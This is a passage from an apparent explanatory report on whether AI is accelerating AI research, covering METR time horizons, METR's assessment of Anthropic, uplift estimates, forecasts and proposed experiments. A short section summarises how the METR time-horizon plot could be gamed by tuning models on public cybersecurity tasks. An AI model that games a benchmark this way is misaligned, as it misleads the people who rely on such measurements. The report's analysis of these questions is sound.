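METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, which is how long a task takes people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon may itself need only minutes for tasks that take people three hours.

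The newsletter Understanding AI lists the horizons of some well-known models:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 update of the measure, describes this change as an increase from about threefold to tenfold growth a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their total compute.

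These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some of these times come from only one or two people, or from a guess when nobody finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28 hours.

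METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical expert, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and progress would be even faster than it looks.

### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. For time horizons, this means the success curve no longer falls to 50% within the range of tasks that people have timed, so METR has to extrapolate, and the result depends heavily on a few of the longest tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

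ECI can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, but it has to estimate their difficulty from the few models tested on them. Until harder benchmarks are added, saturation hides progress. A model that goes from 97% to 98% may have improved a lot, and if the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 98%.

Tuning models to a benchmark, by contrast, makes progress look faster. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this would be easy with time horizons. The part of the plot it examined, which covers tasks of a few hours, depended on only 14 tasks, and descriptions of the candidate tasks were public. Many were about cybersecurity, so a developer who trained a model on hacking contests could lengthen its time horizon without making it much better at anything else. The post shows that this is possible, but not that any developer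 has done it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic used evidence that outsiders normally lack. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

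METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. But METR learned when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment. A model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is mainly the AECI trend. In its main analysis, METR found that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

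That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed (the spacing of the rungs in the ladder example), the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public data are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and a near tripling.

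METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not resolve the disagreement.

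### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to infer in three steps how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

The first step is from overall progress to software progress. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double, because software has to provide all of the acceleration. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two to four takes three units from software, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the total, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. This step assumes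 that equal gains in AECI reflect equal percentage gains in effective compute.

The second step is to work out how much labour would have to increase to produce that speed-up in software progress. Cotra uses the standard growth equation and gives experiment compute and labour equal weight. If only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. This assumes that experiment compute grows no faster than before and that the pace of software progress is proportional to research effort.

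The answer is sensitive to the weight given to compute. The table shows the same calculation with weights from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, from OpenAI's survey of its researchers, and from Ho and Whitfill.

| Weight on experiment compute | Uplift for 2 times the software progress | Uplift for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.59 (OpenAI's survey) | 5.4 | 15 |
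| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 | 27 |

The low end agrees with Kwa, who guessed in July that research would go twice as fast overall once researcher uplift reached about 3.5.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. At a doubled pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, today's uplift may have to be about 10.

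A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, software progress is now 2.5 times as fast, and the returns to research effort (r) are 2. To sustain that pace, the uplift has to start at 2.5 squared, or 6.25, and rise to about 9 after three months and about 32 after a year. If r is 1, it has to reach about 14 after three months and 170 after a year. Even if r is 2, AI could hardly have caused the whole acceleration since October 2025 by itself, because nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift near 32. Either other causes produced much of the acceleration at first, as METR believes, or experiment compute grew faster than Cotra assumes.

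Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is like each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12, which Cotra sees as some support for the estimate. But that number comes from informal polls conducted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

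### More experiments need more chips

Of Cotra's assumptions, the one about experiment compute is the easiest to doubt. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more experiments ready to run has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would have increased its experiment compute in proportion to AI uplift. If so, under Greenblatt's weights, labour accounts for 55% of the extra software progress and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's own share is 44% and compute's is 36%.

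METR's finding about compute doesn't contradict this, because METR ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models, not in the compute for experiments. One Anthropic researcher METR interviewed reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

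If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's second step no longer involves squaring, because research effort triples when labour and experiment compute both triple. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then require an uplift of only 2 to 3, close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. The doubled pace would be easier to believe, because it would not require researchers to work ten times as fast.

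But Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, only an argument about what a sensible company would do. The argument assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, but Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training or from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli concedes this point but thinks costs would have to rise implausibly fast to bring AI's share back up to 80%.

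METR may also have counted the extra chips as part of AI's effect, since they would have been much less useful without AI to write the experiments. That is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but it would be misleading for predicting a software explosion, because the stock of chips would then be fixed and the 36% would disappear.

### Was it one large model?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and calculated that it scored 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and cheaper model, was only one point above that trend. The jump therefore looks more like the result of one unusually large model than of Anthropic learning to improve all its models faster.

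Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible explanations soon after the jump. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. AI might have been getting better at long tasks in a way that builds on itself. Or AI might have been speeding up the researchers. Todd notes that a larger model brings future progress forward, but that a company can't keep increasing its compute at that rate.

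Later models have weakened the case for a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single step at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The unreleased models that METR included improve too fast to fit that account, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

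A one-time jump could still account for part of the speed-up. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards, the redrawn version fitted the data quite well, and its new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 matters for forecasts because only a steeper trend keeps adding to progress every year.

### Was Anthropic just late?

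Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the second case, the other companies' scores would be misleading and the higher estimate could be right.

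In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning could explain a late start. The ECI trend for the best models became about twice as steep in the second half of 2024, mostly because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's trend didn't steepen until late 2025, when its slope also about doubled. The data are sparse, but they show a roughly straight trend before and after that change. nostalgebraist argues that if AI had sped up an industry already moving at the new pace, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning,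 a year later.

This is the strongest of the rival explanations, partly because it doesn't depend on coding agents. Nobody credits agents with the 2024 acceleration, since they weren't good enough then. It also fits METR's belief that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring, which would be another such cause, was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

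According to METR, these causes produced much of the acceleration at first, but AI had largely replaced them by October 2026. The AECI trend alone can't confirm this shift, because a steady trend would look the same whichever cause was behind it. METR saw evidence for the shift, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. Readers who trust METR's judgement therefore have reason to give AI more weight than the public data justify, while others have little reason to prefer METR's explanation to nostalgebraist's.

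### Progress on what kind of task?

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where somebody can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Salvaggio's criticism of evidence from checkable tasks therefore applies to it. If companies are directing more of their training at checkable tasks, AECI could rise twice as fast while research judgement improves no faster than before.

One reply is Patel's point that much of AI development is itself checkable. The other is that judgement has also been improving. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, although METR's account is mainly about AI helping people. Neither reply shows that judgement is improving twice as fast as before, and METR doesn't claim that it is.

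### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

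Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. That is plausible but not certain, because the policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, and the period METR used, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio, and at the all-developer figure of 1.4, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold. Tadepalli's argument is also relevant to the second condition if much of the acceleration came from extra chips for experiments.

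Anthropic had been more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests of AI's abilities were saturating.

Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that an overall figure above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

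METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, a possibility that was the main subject of discussion by autumn.

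Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied publicly to the assessment. He shared many of METR's conclusions and agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

### What a doubling is evidence for

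A doubled pace is evidence against the prediction that AI would make no noticeable difference to progress by 2026. It also surprised people who take the idea of an explosion seriously. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even a speed-up of 1.4 times would exceed Greenblatt's range, although some of it may have nothing to do with AI.

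METR's main result is much weaker evidence about whether the gains compound, because it compares just two rates, one before October 2025 and one after. If the gains compound, the second rate should keep rising, from 29 AECI points a year to perhaps 40 and then 60, whereas after a single speed-up it would stay near 29 for a while and then fall. A year of scores from a handful of models is too little to show which is happening, especially when the choice of scale alone can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

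Tadepalli's argument also makes the compounding harder to judge. If Anthropic had to give its researchers far more experiment compute to double the pace, the doubling is not evidence that the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself. Progress could still keep speeding up for as long as Anthropic can get more chips.

Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. This finding favours the explosion view over an early fizzle, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

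## What researchers and forecasters expect

The measurements so far fit both an explosion and a single speed-up, so predictions about the next few years depend heavily on judgement. Surveys can show where informed people disagree, and old forecasts can show whose judgement has been better. Neither is direct evidence about the feedback loop, because most respondents have seen the same benchmarks and trends as everyone else.

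### Company researchers and academics

Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A common reason was that it would speed up all the other risks.

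The 20 out of 25 can't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who had already thought hard about automated research were much more likely to be in the sample.

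Participants could also call something a severe risk without expecting it to happen. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 must have both named the risk and had these doubts. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student didn't think current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But the student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining within a year or two. OpenAI has said that Codex helped with insights for pretraining, which may be an early example.

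Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that believers are the ones who leave academia to join them. These explanations could all be true, and they don't settle who is right. But they do mean that the result of any such survey depends on how many people from each side the organisers recruit.

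Participants agreed more about what would be hard to automate. Fifteen of them, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. The agents that later dropped their best ideas after small, quick tests had much the same problem.

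### Experts and superforecasters

Interviews can bring out people's reasons but rarely produce numbers that anyone can check later. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey that asked for probabilities. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions on general topics.

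The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

METR then asked how hypothetical test results would change these answers:

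- If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, neither group would learn much. Many participants already expected this by 2027.
- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would think a threefold pace more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

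METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. But nearly all the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to pass this test, although the median of eight people can also stay the same when individuals change their minds. The third result is the most relevant to the main positions because it shows that people disagree about what happens after AI can do the research, as well as when it will be able to.

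The two groups disagreed most about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold pace. The experts generally took a threefold pace to mean that AI would match people at most things. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

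There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could change the medians substantially. The main question also covers acceleration from any cause, including faster growth in chips, although both groups thought that unlikely.

Doubling the pace of progress would produce four years of progress in two years, but the question requires six. However, METR measured Anthropic's doubling against the pace in 2024 and 2025, while the survey's baseline is 2018 to 2023. The best models had already begun to improve faster in 2024, so the current pace may be closer to three times the survey's baseline than a doubling of that baseline would be.

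### Two forecasts with dates

In May 2026, Clark used public information to forecast a 60% chance that a frontier model will autonomously train its own successor by the end of 2028. If pushed, he says 30% for 2027, because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI hasn't yet clearly shown. If both figures are cumulative, they imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

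The definition doesn't specify how much better the successor has to be or how much the training may cost. A model that repeated a known recipe with more compute might qualify, even if people still came up with all the new ideas. Clark also expects someone to demonstrate the same thing earlier with a smaller model, which people could easily mistake for the event he is forecasting.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, and the milestones it forecasts are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

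The dates below come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, with medians somewhat later |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
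| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A Superhuman AI Researcher is not quite full automation, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. A company could reach that point and still do better with AI and people working together.

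The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that using AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. Among simulated futures with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

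These methods give fairly similar results, but several use data from the same company. One extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation, and such shares can jump when many tasks cross a threshold at once. Another extrapolates self-reported labour uplift, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too high.

If a measured result had a very low probability under a model, the model, the measurement or both may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up really was 4%, and that an investigation like METR's would report it 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The report would then raise the chance only to 27%. Lifland and colleagues have other evidence of fast progress, and their 4% was probably too low to begin with. But filtering simulations to match 1.7 treats that figure as known, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a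 total speed-up of only 1.3.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated its progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

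Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

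Forecasts of revenue were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters, including those who most underestimated progress on benchmarks, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Some of the errors in forecasting benchmark results are smaller than they sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a comment under the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 and 2030 forecasts differed by about three problems.

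Forecasts about the speed-up itself are much rarer and harder to score. They can stay in dispute even after the year is over, whereas a benchmark score settles a forecast about a benchmark. Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That range was far too low if METR's central estimate is right. But if AI accounts for 80% of the increase in METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, AI's own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.32, just above the range.

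The forecasts in *AI 2027* have fared differently on the two kinds of question. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the two later raised to about 75%. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. If both figures are right, the scenario was too fast on most of what it predicted but underestimated the speed-up from AI, which matters most for an explosion.

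### Does a good record carry over to compounding?

Forecasters who have predicted benchmarks and revenue well are worth listening to about when AI will be able to do more of the research, but their record is a much weaker reason to trust them about whether the gains will compound.

The successes and failures aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who bet on the new trend would have beaten most experts on many questions at once, but that is closer to one good prediction than to ten. Such a record is also weak evidence about whether progress will compound. A forecaster who always extends the latest trend would have done well but would never predict an explosion, since an explosion means that progress becomes faster than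 the trend.

Even surveys about AI speeding up its own development tend to measure other things. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its late 2025 survey to find out whether people expected this feedback loop, but the results it highlights are about coding scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres. A forecaster could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about how fast ideas get harder to find.

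In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He thinks an explosion is only moderately more likely than he did before, and that it "could go either way". He says he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be, but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains don't compound.

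Davidson examines the same links in the loop that Cunningham and colleagues try to measure. He thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he once did. He also argues that labour has roughly doubled the pace without running short of compute. In his view, this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, although compute could still become a limit later. His argument assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments didn't grow faster than before, but Tadepalli argues that it probably did.

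Davidson points out that if the acceleration came from something other than AI's help with research, such as reinforcement learning, then research effort must be producing more progress than expected, which also strengthens the loop. That holds for as long as researchers keep finding gains of that size. If reinforcement learning was a single lucky find, it is weak evidence about the returns to the next few years of research.

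The most relevant track record would come from numerical forecasts of the speed-up. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both made one for 2026, and both expected a smaller speed-up than METR's central estimate.

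## Measurements that could tell the positions apart

A forecast helps to settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. CSET's workshop found that in the dispute over automated AI research they often don't, because each side can explain away the evidence against it. People who expect slow progress can say that the bottlenecks they predict haven't appeared yet, and people who expect fast progress can say that developers will soon remove any that have. Toner and colleagues warn that it may therefore be hard to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out.

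Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. It arises when the available evidence fits several theories, so people can agree on the facts but disagree about what explains them. METR's assessment of Anthropic produced an example within two weeks, when two writers responded to it differently without having to deny each other's facts. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of the doubled pace puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Salvaggio pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

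### Fixing predictions in advance

The usual remedy is for each side to write down its predictions before the results arrive, with a date, a measure and a number. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and most predicted that solving the engineering benchmarks of the time would significantly accelerate AI research. Models have since become much better at such benchmarks, and research at Anthropic seems to have sped up, which fits the prediction. But "significantly" could mean 20% or tenfold, so people with opposite views could both claim to have been right.

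The baseline has to stay fixed too. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quoted Anthropic's threshold for automated research as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By November, according to Cotra, the comparison was with the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The best models began to improve faster in 2024, so the same measurements could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

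### How much a result should change anyone's mind

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone thinks the explosion and fizzle views are equally likely. If a doubled pace in 2026 has a probability of 0.8 under the explosion view and 0.6 under the fizzle view, seeing the doubling multiplies the odds of the explosion view over the fizzle view by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. The probability of the explosion view rises from 50% to only 57%, because the doubling was fairly likely under both views.

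Now suppose both sides also predict whether, a year after the doubling, the pace will have reached four times the old rate with compute growing no faster than before. The probability of this is 0.5 under the explosion view and 0.05 under the fizzle view. If it happens, the odds shift tenfold toward the explosion view, and the probability of that view rises from 57% to 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 41%, because even under the explosion view there was just an even chance of reaching that pace by then.

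The condition about compute matters a great deal. If companies could also buy chips faster, a fourfold pace might have a probability of 0.3 under the fizzle view, and observing that pace would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

Measurement errors also weaken the test. Suppose an assessment reports a fourfold pace 80% of the time when the pace is that high, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The report has a probability of 0.45 on the explosion view and 0.135 on the fizzle view, so it shifts the odds about threefold instead of tenfold. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic depended heavily on assumptions about task difficulty, so a better way to measure difficulty could help as much as a bolder prediction.

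### Fewer chips, more agents

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI labour can replace experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how this affects what they invent. A company would learn more if it also varied the supply of AI agents. It might give each of 80 projects either its usual experiment compute or a tenth of it and, separately, either its usual number of agents or a hundred times as many. After six months, a separate team would test every project's output at the same scale.

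The changes have to be this large because the effects of smaller ones would be too similar to tell apart. In the growth model, if labour and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, doubling the agents raises research effort by 41%. At the lower elasticity that Epoch AI took from manufacturing, the increase is 38%, and no experiment of this size could detect the difference. But if a project had a tenth of the chips and a hundred times the agents, its research effort would be about three times the usual level at the first elasticity and about half the usual level at the second. An explosion without new chips requires a result close to the first. On the Amdahl view, extra agents would do little for any project and more of an experienced researcher's time would help much more, so the company should vary that time as well.

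If the projects with many agents did poorly, the agents might have lacked chips, or they might have had plenty and wasted them on badly chosen experiments. Repeating the study with a better model would help separate these explanations, because better judgement should raise output even with the same number of chips. Six months may also be too short for people to learn to work with less compute. And the projects with small budgets might borrow results from the others, which would hide the effect of their smaller budgets.

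Only AI companies could run this experiment at a useful scale. They could protect their best projects by randomising only those that managers were unsure about funding. Universities could try a small version by varying the chips and agents available for tasks like those in PostTrainBench.

### Can AI keep improving its own data?

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Patel and Han have done this for small models, but their results cover what people achieved with a growing supply of text. In an explosion, AI would have to keep improving the data without people.

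Researchers could test that by giving agents a fixed collection of human text and letting them filter it, rewrite it and add new problems over several rounds. After each round, the researchers would train the same small model from scratch on the result. The explosion view predicts that the gains will continue from round to round, while a fizzle caused by scarce data would make them shrink quickly. On the Amdahl view, progress would stop until people contributed something new, such as examples of good answers to questions that no program can check.

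Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can already produce other kinds of training material. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. The number of environments doesn't show how much a model learns from each additional one.

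The main confounder is that a strong model can pass on its abilities through the text it writes. A small model trained on that text would improve, but partly because of the compute spent on training the strong model. The agents that write the data should therefore be no more capable than the model trained on it. This limits the test to models good enough to act as agents, which makes it expensive for a university but easy for a company.

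### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Whitfill and Wu get two opposite estimates of substitution, depending on whether they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training run. A company could investigate this assumption by testing 50 proposed changes at several small scales and recording, before any large run, which ones it expects to work. It would then train larger models with each change and count how many predictions were correct.

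One round of this would show how small an informative experiment can be today. The positions disagree about how that size will change, so the company would have to repeat the measurement. If researchers need experiments a hundredth the size of the main run now and a thousandth in two years, the same chips can test ten times as many ideas, which would favour the explosion view. If the fraction stays at a hundredth however many automated researchers work on the problem, the compute version of the fizzle view looks much stronger.

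Company records can't replace this experiment, because companies normally scale up only the ideas that did well in small tests. The records therefore contain almost nothing about ideas that looked useless in small tests but would have worked at large scale. Automated researchers might miss such ideas, so the company would also have to scale up a random sample of the ideas it rejected.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing anything at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Outsiders could still check whether predictions get steadily worse as the gap between the small and large experiments widens. They could also ask AI models for predictions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If such predictions became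 reliable, researchers could skip many of the small experiments as well.

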